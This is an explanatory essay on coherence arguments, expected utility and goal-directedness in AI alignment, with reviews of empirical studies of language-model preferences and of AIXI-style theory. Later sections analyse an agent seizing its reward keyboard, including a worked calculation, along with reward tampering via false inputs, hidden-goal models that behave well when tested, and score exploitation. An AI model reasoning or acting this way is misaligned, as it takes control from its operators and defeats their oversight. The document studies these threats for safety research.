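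### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Shah's own objection is that maximising expected utility is too easy. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives the agent 1 each time it does what the policy prescribes for its history so far, and 0 each time it does anything else. The policy maximises this function. A robot that twitches at random is therefore an expected utility maximiser, since some function gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. The taxi traveller is one too, if we suppose that the traveller likes circular trips. People who buy a round-the-world ticket also pay to end up where they started, and we don't usually think of them as victims of a money pump.

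Many arguments about dangerous AI require a goal-directed agent, meaning roughly one that steers the world towards certain outcomes. The twitching robot maximises a utility function without being goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* both accept this inference, although the latter adds that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

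Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined what coherence could mean for observed behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about hypothetical choices at a single moment, whereas the taxi rides happen one after another. To apply the axioms to the rides, we have to decide what counts as an outcome.

One option is to define preferences over states of the world, meaning snapshots at a given time. The traveller is then incoherent, but so are people with sensible goals. Ngo imagines a writer who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. A single snapshot might not show whether she succeeded, since the records could be lost or false. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state, because the traveller who gets back to Berkeley is older and remembers three taxi rides. The other option is to define preferences over whole histories, which allows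 for the writer's goal but also for the traveller's and the robot's.

We normally ignore such differences because we don't care about them, but no axiom requires an agent to ignore them. Ngo concludes that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is explicitly a matter of judgement.

One reply is to define outcomes by the process that produces the agent, so that two histories count as the same outcome if nothing in that process would distinguish between them. No training process is likely to reward one exact sequence of random twitches over another, so we can no longer describe the robot's twitches as the best possible. If a training process scores a delivery system on the parcels it has delivered by evening, driving in circles lowers the score. Training then discourages a preference for driving in circles,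 even though a utility function over histories could represent it.

This reply makes the argument informative again, but the argument now rests on the fact that training rewards results. Shah never denied that people might build goal-directed systems for such reasons, only that the theorems alone could show that systems would be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends an intermediate claim, that coherence arguments give a reason to expect a push towards goal-directedness without making it logically necessary. For instance, if part of a system already pursues outcomes, that part has a reason to get rid of habits that interfere with them.

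### What optimisation removes

Yudkowsky's second premise can hold even if nobody recognises incoherence as such, because he expects each of three pressures to remove the loss without any knowledge of decision theory. The traveller may notice the missing $150 and do something different next time. Programmers would rather not have their system spend money on circular taxi rides. A training process that rewards having money at the end of the day will reinforce whatever the system does instead.

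This argument applies only to incoherence that an agent can remove with little computation. An agent that gives a theorem a higher probability after someone mentions a useful lemma would have needed a lot of computation to think of every lemma in advance. Yudkowsky considers two ways to make "appears coherent" precise despite this limit. Advanced agents might strictly obey a bounded form of Bayesian rationality whose details are still missing, or people might only be unable to predict a large violation in advance. He bases any practical conclusions on the second.

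The argument for the second is that if a prediction of incoherence is simple enough for us to make, an agent with much more computing power can make it too, and can change its behaviour before the loss occurs. If the incoherence is large enough for us to care about, it probably causes the agent enough loss to be worth removing. This argument doesn't cover pressures that systematically miss one kind of incoherence, as a training process might even if it is strong enough to produce a powerful agent. Yudkowsky accepts this as a loophole, but adds that the flaw would last only if the agent also tolerated it once it could change itself.

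Bales doubts that immunity to exploitation is worth what it costs. Suppose a company's board has three members, who rank the cities for its head office as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | San Jose | San Francisco | Berkeley |
| Bob | San Francisco | Berkeley | San Jose |
| Carol | Berkeley | San Jose | San Francisco |

Each board member's preferences are consistent. But two of the three prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, two prefer San Jose to San Francisco, and two prefer Berkeley to San Jose, so the board's majority preferences form a cycle, like the taxi traveller's. Competition puts companies under strong pressure to decide well, yet many boards vote by majority. Bales infers that either these cycles do little damage or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

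He also points out that a money pump works only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. That person could instead lie to the agent or use better information about the stock market, and coherent preferences don't protect against either. Teaching an agent about finance might therefore be a better use of effort than making its preferences coherent.

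An agent with cyclic preferences may even have a reason not to remove the cycle when it builds a successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without a cycle must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which its maker considers worse.

Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation pushes advanced systems towards coherence, mostly in situations they are likely to meet, but may not bring them close to it. This is compatible with much of what Yudkowsky claims. A board that moved its head office three times in a row would notice the expense and would probably stop long before it adopted a new voting system. Optimisation would have removed the visible loss while leaving the cyclic preferences in place.

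### Are people and animals a counterexample?

Evolution has optimised animals for hundreds of millions of years, and humans are the most capable agents we know. Yet humans are still incoherent in ways that other humans can predict. As Yudkowsky himself mentions, psychologists can reliably get people to reverse their preferences in the laboratory.

*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023), which DragonGod labels low-confidence speculation, builds a more general case on this. A strongly coherent system, in DragonGod's sense, acts roughly as if it were maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. No known animal fits that description. Fear, play and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people value friendship for its own sake, not as a way to have more descendants. DragonGod therefore expects capable systems to have values that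 influence their decisions in particular contexts, rather than one goal that governs everything. Training would strengthen some of these values and weaken others.

One reader replied that such an agent could still become more coherent. Someone who loves both dogs and diamonds will learn not to waste money that could have bought more of either. They can do this without a single formula for trading dogs against diamonds in every situation, and they may not want one, since adopting it would change what they care about. Other readers argued that agents of this kind could build strongly coherent machines even if they never became strongly coherent themselves. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable utility maximiser directly, because the only capable systems we can make come from search processes such as training. A reader then suggested putting a capable mind in a loop that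 generates plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best.

The essay gives a good reason not to assume that an intelligent system must have one fixed goal. It bears less directly on Yudkowsky's argument, which would allow an agent to have shifting, contextual values as long as people couldn't foresee them causing a large and avoidable loss. The laboratory findings are a bigger problem for his argument, because the people in those experiments are products of strong optimisation. His best answer is that evolution optimised us for a world without the gambles economists use in experiments, so the pressure was strong but not general enough to shape those choices. The same could be true of an AI system whose training left out some kinds of decision.

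### Agents made powerful by computing power alone

Yudkowsky and Bagiński give two arguments for the third premise, either of which would be enough. The first is that the practical ways of making a powerful agent tend to involve a lot of strong, general optimisation, so most agents that reach a relevant level of power will already have undergone it. The second is that an agent that powerful would be able to improve itself and would have reasons to do so.

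The premise therefore fails only for a system to which neither argument applies. Yudkowsky and Bagiński describe one, made by running known algorithms with a great deal of computing power and preventing the result from modifying itself or building other agents. Suppose a programmer writes a planner for the courier company with a fixed rule that overvalues certainty, as most people do in the Allais gambles. On a computer a million times faster, the planner will examine far more routes but score them by the same rule. It could become very powerful and still pay two cents for the switch, and anyone who had read its code could predict this.

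Keeping such a system from changing itself looks harder than building it. If the planner could edit its own code, it might trace the missing cents to the rule and rewrite the rule. If it could hire a programmer or write a second planner, it might get the same result without editing its own code. Yudkowsky once estimated a 75 per cent probability that relevant agents will have undergone strong, general optimisation.

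It isn't always clear whether a system has undergone strong, general optimisation. Shah objected that known algorithms, such as the standard methods for finding the shortest route by road, can themselves be highly optimised. Neural networks are also hard to classify. Developers make them by applying a known training algorithm with enormous computing power, which resembles the counterexample. But the training algorithm optimises the network, so the network has certainly undergone strong optimisation. Whether that optimisation was also general depends on how much the network's later behaviour resembles what it did in training.

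Yudkowsky leaves open two further exceptions. The space of possible minds is so large that the argument probably doesn't apply to some designs, for reasons nobody has thought of. There may also be a better method of reasoning than probability and expected utility that humans haven't had time to discover. He therefore advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if an advanced agent turned out not to be coherent. Anyone who wanted to keep an agent incoherent for safety would have to counteract both the pressures that produced it and its own attempts to improve itself.

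### World models without rationality axioms

A different argument supports one item on Yudkowsky's list, the agent's model of the world, without assuming anything about coherence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

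The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, with probabilities that never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, and it sees the whole state at every step.

A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as loading the parcel, delivering it and returning to the depot. Its depth is the number of steps. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as delivering the parcel or leaving it with a neighbour. Richens and colleagues require the agent to do reasonably well at every goal up to some depth n. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

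The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between alternatives. Suppose we don't know how often road A floods, but a courier who always picks the more likely alternative does. We give the courier a goal it can meet in either of two ways: turn left now and then find road A flooded on at most k of the next 20 trips, or turn right now and then find it flooded on more than k. The courier's first turn shows which outcome it thinks is more likely. If the true probability of a flood is 0.3 on each trip, the chance of more than 5 floods is about 58 per cent, and the chance of at most 6 is about 61 per cent. The courier will therefore turn right when k is 5 and left when k is 6. Dividing 6 by 20 gives the probability of a flood, 0.3.

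A less competent courier might turn the wrong way when the two alternatives are close, which blurs the estimate. For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P at 0.3, δ at 0.1 and a depth of 101, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth, and at a depth of 10,001 it is within 0.007. Even an agent whose success rate at the greater depth is 90 per cent below the best possible must encode the probability to within about 0.02. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and δ is still 0.1, the bound at a depth of 101 is almost 0.005, about five times the probability itself, so an agent can be competent at goals of that depth while knowing very little about events that rare.

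An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal at every goal it can achieve with its next action, no one can infer anything about the environment's probabilities from its choices.

They also tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error was smaller for agents that could handle deeper goals. This suggests that the result can hold approximately even when the theorem's assumptions fail, at least in a very small environment.

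The theorem assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, but parts of a bounded agent's environment are hidden. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about those parts. The theorem also requires that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent accidents such as driving the van into deep water. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. It also does not show that the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, since the probabilities in the proof never change.

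Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's beliefs from its coherent preferences. Those beliefs need not be true. One could assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts purely at random, even though it has learned nothing about its surroundings. Their theorem is about the real environment and doesn't assume that the agent satisfies any rationality axioms. They note that current systems don't satisfy them.

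For the same reason, the theorem puts no constraint on the agent's preferences. Someone else supplies the goals, and the agent only has to be good at achieving whichever one it gets. It could have an excellent model of the roads and reach any city on request, but still pay $150 to travel from Berkeley back to Berkeley when it chooses its own destinations.

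## What tests of current AI systems show

Asking a language model to choose between pairs of cities can show whether its preferences are circular, but not whether it would spend money to act on them. A courier company testing a new driver would face the same problem. It could ask the driver to choose between many pairs of bonuses and look for contradictions. It could promise the driver a favourite bonus and see whether deliveries get faster. Or it could send the driver on the same trip 30 times and check whether any wrong turn is always the same one. A driver could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

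Researchers have run a version of each test on language models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Stronger models have appeared since, so the way results change with a model's size and skill matters more than any single score.

### Choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answer A or B. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers repeated the questions with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one. Their 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they tested only some of them, using earlier answers to pick the most informative pairs.

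They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Because a model's answers vary, each outcome gets a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single number. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the parrot has a mean of 1, the property right has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

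The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles like the taxi traveller's. Choosing at random between the outcomes in each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of these sets formed a cycle.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively, and they interpret this as a sign that the models can compare more outcomes. But when a model must answer A or B, its answers can't directly show a preferential gap. An even split between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album could mean indifference or a gap. To tell which, a researcher would have to add a dollar to the egg and ask again.

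The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, as an expected utility maximiser does. This held even when a model had to work out the probabilities. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. In another test, with 20 short scenarios, larger models tended to value a situation by the outcomes it was likely to lead to. That pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

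An agent whose preferences are consistent at one moment may still reverse them later. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or another sum later, its choices closely matched hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of money falls quickly over the first months of waiting and more slowly after that. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + n/4, where n is the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in a month, which it values at $960. But it prefers $1,200 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, since it values them at about $282 and $250. If it applies the same formula a year later, it will prefer the $1,000. Hyperbolic curves fitted the larger models better, so greater size may not remove this kind of inconsistency.

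An AI system can have consistent preferences that nobody wanted it to have. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

### Choices that depend on the menu

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied choices between investments in more detail. They offered twelve models pairs of portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

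When one portfolio in a pair had both a higher return and less risk, all twelve models preferred it. Their choices were also highly transitive, meaning that if a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C. The rate was at least 95 per cent for eleven of the models and 86 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

But the models also responded to features that should make no difference. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave almost all the probability to one letter. This was harmless in itself, since either answer led to the same investment, but Buchanan and Foster had to present the pairs in both orders and average out the effect of position before testing transitivity. A user who asks only once may therefore get less consistent choices, especially between nearly equal options.

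A third option could also change the odds between the other two. Suppose a model picks portfolio A 80 per cent of the time and portfolio B 20 per cent, which is odds of 4 to 1. Under a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding a portfolio that is worse than both should leave those odds at 4 to 1. Buchanan and Foster scored this with the index

2 / (1 + factor by which the odds change),

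which is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change threefold. The average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, with Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.50.

Despite its name, this condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing the same extra gamble into two options. A model can violate the condition and still keep its ranking. If the odds in favor of A fall from 4:1 to 4:3, the model still prefers A, but less strongly. The violation matters in practice mainly when the model is nearly indifferent.

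Every model was averse to risk, but some much more than others. Buchanan and Foster describe a model's preferences with the utility function

U = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is now the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, and another returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. The β of 0.0031 estimated for Qwen 3 8B favours the second, while the 0.0114 estimated for Ministral 3 8B favours the first. A user who simply asks for the better portfolio therefore gets whatever attitude to risk the model happens to have. Developers can change that attitude, as Buchanan and Foster showed by training Llama 3.1 8B to match levels of risk aversion they had chosen.

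### Working for a preferred outcome

A standard agent uses its preferences to decide what to do. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards testing this by asking models open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These answers are still stated preferences, so they do not show whether the models would act on them.

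Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would do better work for an outcome they preferred. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four domains. Three were about saving lives (of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species), and the fourth was about political policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, so the stated preferences were very consistent.

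Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese into English. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

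The more attractive outcome made no clear difference. Across 8,400 comparisons, the writing produced for it won 51.2 per cent of the time, not counting ties, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. Zhou and Ackerman also found no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A small effect is still possible, but it would be much smaller than one would expect if the rankings strongly motivated the models.

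Other changes to the instructions did affect the writing:

| Comparison | Win rate of the version named first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvements.

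The models evidently weren't doing their best, because an appeal for effort made them write better. This also helps to answer the objection that a tie between the two versions is consistent with maximising expected utility. An agent that loses nothing by writing well, and prefers even the low-ranked outcome to no outcome, should do its best in both versions, which could produce a tie. Someone could still argue that effort has some hidden downside for a model, or that the models didn't believe the sponsor would pay.

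The result for harmful causes shows that a promised consequence can affect how well the models write, but not that they weighed the consequence by its utility. Zhou and Ackerman deliberately picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the poorer writing may be a learned response to harmful material, much as a shocked rat may avoid a corner without planning to.

The gap between stated preferences and behaviour may also depend on the kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well the models performed tasks. Researchers measure these preferences by having models choose between options, and giving advice or refusing is closer to that than performing a task is.

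### Errors that change from run to run

A model can also fail inconsistently, by doing something different each time it attempts the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and approaches 1 if nearly all of the error comes from differences between runs.

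For a programming task, the researchers count a passed test as 1 and a failed test as 0, and the correct result is to pass them all. Suppose three models each write a program many times, and two tests check every attempt:

| | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model Y | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
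| Model Z | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

X and Y fail equally often, but X always fails the same test. Z has the highest error-incoherence although it fails least.

Error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. If the taxi traveller goes round the same loop every day, the error never varies, so the error-incoherence is 0 even though the traveller's preferences form a cycle.

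Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included difficult science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though they chose this example because it was one of the most variable.

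Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Splitting SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

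Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So extra reasoning doesn't always make errors less consistent, even though error-incoherence rose with the length of an attempt. An attempt may run long because the model is no longer making progress.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the rise noisy. The results were clearer when they trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests they learned what the target was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. These models had at most 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while the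 largest Qwen3 model in the study had 32 billion.

The paper also includes a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent when the first group had ranked them as more intelligent. With so few participants, the survey is weak evidence even about people's opinions.

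Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, cutting the variance to about a tenth by averaging ten answers. An agent acting in the world often can't use this remedy. A courier can combine ten route plans before leaving, but can't make ten trips and average them if the first one leaves the van in deep water.

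### The dispute over error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. The LessWrong user RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure can't support this conclusion. It would count a rock as coherent because a rock always does the same thing, and it would count nearly all the error of an almost perfect model, with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, as incoherent.

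Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the nearly perfect model would still be reassuring in one respect, because any unintended goal it pursued would probably differ from one occasion to the next. He added that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a task for the rock and a correct result. He also apologised for the hasty blog post that accompanied the paper, and the authors revised it. They now use the narrower term "error-incoherence" for what they originally called "incoherence".

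The programming example supports part of RobertM's objection. If a model passes a single test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model can therefore score as more incoherent by succeeding more often, which makes comparisons between weak and strong models hard to interpret. The comparison of long and short attempts at the same question largely avoids this problem, because both groups had similar success rates.

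RobertM also argues that the paper emphasises the wrong results on scale, since coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that he claims only that larger models are not consistently more coherent in their errors. The revised post likewise describes the relationship as "inconsistent", and the evidence supports this narrower claim.

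According to another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, high error-incoherence can have at least three causes, each needing a different remedy. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, argues that the paper's experiments don't settle its conclusion, even if one accepts its definition of coherence.

The sharpest disagreement is about models that hide their goals. RobertM says the paper rules out such models by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a deceptive model would consistently cause an outcome its makers didn't want, so its failures would count as bias. That is true if the measurements include times when the model acts on its hidden goal. But if the model tries to answer correctly whenever it suspects a test, the tests will record only its unintended mistakes, which may well vary from run to run.

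A similar problem arises when an agent learns the wrong goal because training rewarded the wrong thing, as when it learns to exploit a flawed score. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious flaw of this kind. They warn that where training does reward the wrong thing, more capable models may make fewer random errors but still make the error that comes from the wrong goal. A standard agent with the wrong utility function would fail in this way, but only on tasks where its goal and its makers' goal call for different actions.

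## Which conclusions carry over from unbounded to bounded agents

Researchers can test only the AI systems they have, but many arguments in alignment theory are about far more capable ones. Theorists therefore often work out what an agent with unlimited computation would do, then ask whether a real agent would do the same. Chess is the usual example of how this approach can succeed.

### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

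In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, an exhibit that seemed to be a chess-playing machine. He concluded, correctly, that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because no move determines the next. In a calculation, each step follows necessarily from the one before, so Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could carry it out.

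His premise is true, but a machine doesn't need to know which reply the opponent will choose, because it can consider all of them. Claude Shannon described how in 1950, in the first paper on computer chess. A win for White counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, both of Black's replies lead to a draw, so the move is worth 0. After the second, one reply wins for White and the other wins for Black. Black would choose the winning reply, so the move is worth −1, and White should play the first move. Working backwards like this from every possible ending gives perfect play. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

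No physical computer could finish that search. Shannon then described programs that look a few moves ahead and judge the positions they reach by rough measures, such as counting the pieces. Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, and it needed several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that can't affect the choice. In the example, a program that knows the first of White's two moves guarantees a draw can reject the second as soon as it finds a winning reply for Black, without examining Black's other reply.

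### Why start with unlimited computation

Yudkowsky's main reason for the method is that someone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with a real computer either. Such a person is confused about what the work consists of, as Poe was. Shannon's outline would have helped Poe more than Deep Blue's code, where decades of engineering obscure the basic idea.

The method also exposes empty definitions. A programmer might decide that the machine should play the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and discover that the phrase has no content only when trying to write that part of the program. Shannon's search is fully defined, because a large enough computer could run it.

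Studying the unbounded problem may be the best way to understand a capable system, but people can build one without that understanding. People played good chess in 1836 without being able to explain how they did it. Developers can likewise train a neural network without understanding why it works.

Yudkowsky has three other reasons. First, it is harder to dodge an objection to a fully specified agent. When someone pointed out that AIXI would try to seize its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant some other agent. Second, more powerful agents may have fewer quirks. Early chess programs made odd moves that reflected their particular algorithms, while people see modern programs as simply making good moves. Third, he thought the AI programs of the time were poorly suited to demonstrating the behaviour that worried him. That reason is weaker now that researchers can watch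 agents exploit a flawed score.

He warns that the method can fail in two ways. The first is that the simplification removes the difficult part of the problem. Suppose we want to know how an agent could safely build a successor, and we let the agent simulate the successor exactly and approve the design if the results are good. This works only if the successor is smaller than the agent, so we learn nothing about how to safely build a more capable one.

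The other failure is to hide the difficulty in a term that nobody can compute. For example, a theorist might respond to the problem of the anvil above AIXI's computer by defining an agent that adds up its expected rewards plus R, where R is the expected utility of everything that damages or alters the agent. Nobody could run this agent, even with unlimited computation, without a rule for calculating R. In both cases, Yudkowsky's remedy is to state exactly what the solution left out and make that a new requirement. He also regards it as a warning sign if a paper was too easy to write.

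### Taking control of the reward

Because AIXI maximises a number that arrives through its input channel, it has a motive to control that channel. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, spell out the argument for a case where an operator rewards AIXI by pressing keys on a computer. If some program can simulate the world, AIXI's prior includes the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses. The hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If AIXI could then take over the keyboard and stop people from taking it back, it would work out how and do it.

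Whether this pays depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Say that honest work brings a reward of 0.8 per cycle. Seizing the keyboard takes 50 cycles, during which AIXI earns nothing. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and then brings 1 per cycle, while failure brings 0 forever. With 1,000 cycles left, the two plans are worth

honest work: 1,000 × 0.8 = 800
seizing the keyboard: 0.9 × 950 = 855,

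so AIXI seizes the keyboard. With 100 cycles left, honest work is worth 80 and the seizure only 45. The two are equal at 450 cycles. If the chance of success were 0.8 or less, honest work would be better however long AIXI had left.

This comparison does not require unlimited computation. A bounded agent could reach the same conclusion if it wanted future reward, understood roughly where the reward came from, and thought of the plan. It could also fail to meet any of these conditions, most obviously by not thinking of the plan.

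Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can rule out the hypothesis that sending the reward was itself the goal. Every reward the agent has received fits this hypothesis perfectly, including any that it sends to itself. Even a well-informed agent therefore may not realise that the operator cares about parcels and uses the keys only to say so.

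A common objection is that training with rewards need not produce an agent that wants reward. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. Cohen replies that an agent's deeper motive makes no difference if it plans for high reward. That is correct, but the monk doesn't plan for high reward. The objection therefore doesn't affect the argument about AIXI, but it makes it uncertain which trained systems the argument covers. The agents in BAITBENCH exploited a flaw in a score, but they didn't take over the process that produced it.

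Designers can also change what the agent maximises. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend "current-RF optimization". RF stands for reward function, the rule that turns events into rewards. The agent judges every future by the rule it has now. If that rule counts delivered parcels, a plan to replace it with one that always pays the maximum scores badly, because the plan delivers no parcels. This removes the motive to rewrite the rule but not the motive to feed it false information. If the rule counts parcels by checking customers' phones, the agent could still gain by making the phones register deliveries that never happened.

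### An agent designed not to seek power

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) keeps the reward and shortens the agent's horizon instead. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types back observations and rewards. BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before it opens, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0. BoMAI can therefore influence the outside world only after its rewards for the episode are final, so power there is of no use to it.

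In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions. The more BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that it calls on the mentor less and less, and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

BoMAI also has to *believe* that outside power is useless, and its experience may not settle this. Its reward could be what the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory, and both hypotheses fit the past equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But under the second, BoMAI might gain by persuading the operator to leave and start some process that changes the stored number.

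To make BoMAI favour the hypothesis about the room over the one about outside tampering, Cohen and colleagues penalise the memory that a hypothesis uses during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ℓ cells gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. The tampering hypothesis needs extra memory to simulate the outside world during the episode, while the room hypothesis can leave that simulation until the episode is over. If β is 1/2 and the simulation takes 20 extra cells, the tampering hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the room hypothesis's weight. BoMAI then plans using only its most probable hypothesis, whereas AIXI can act on an unlikely one if the possible reward is large enough.

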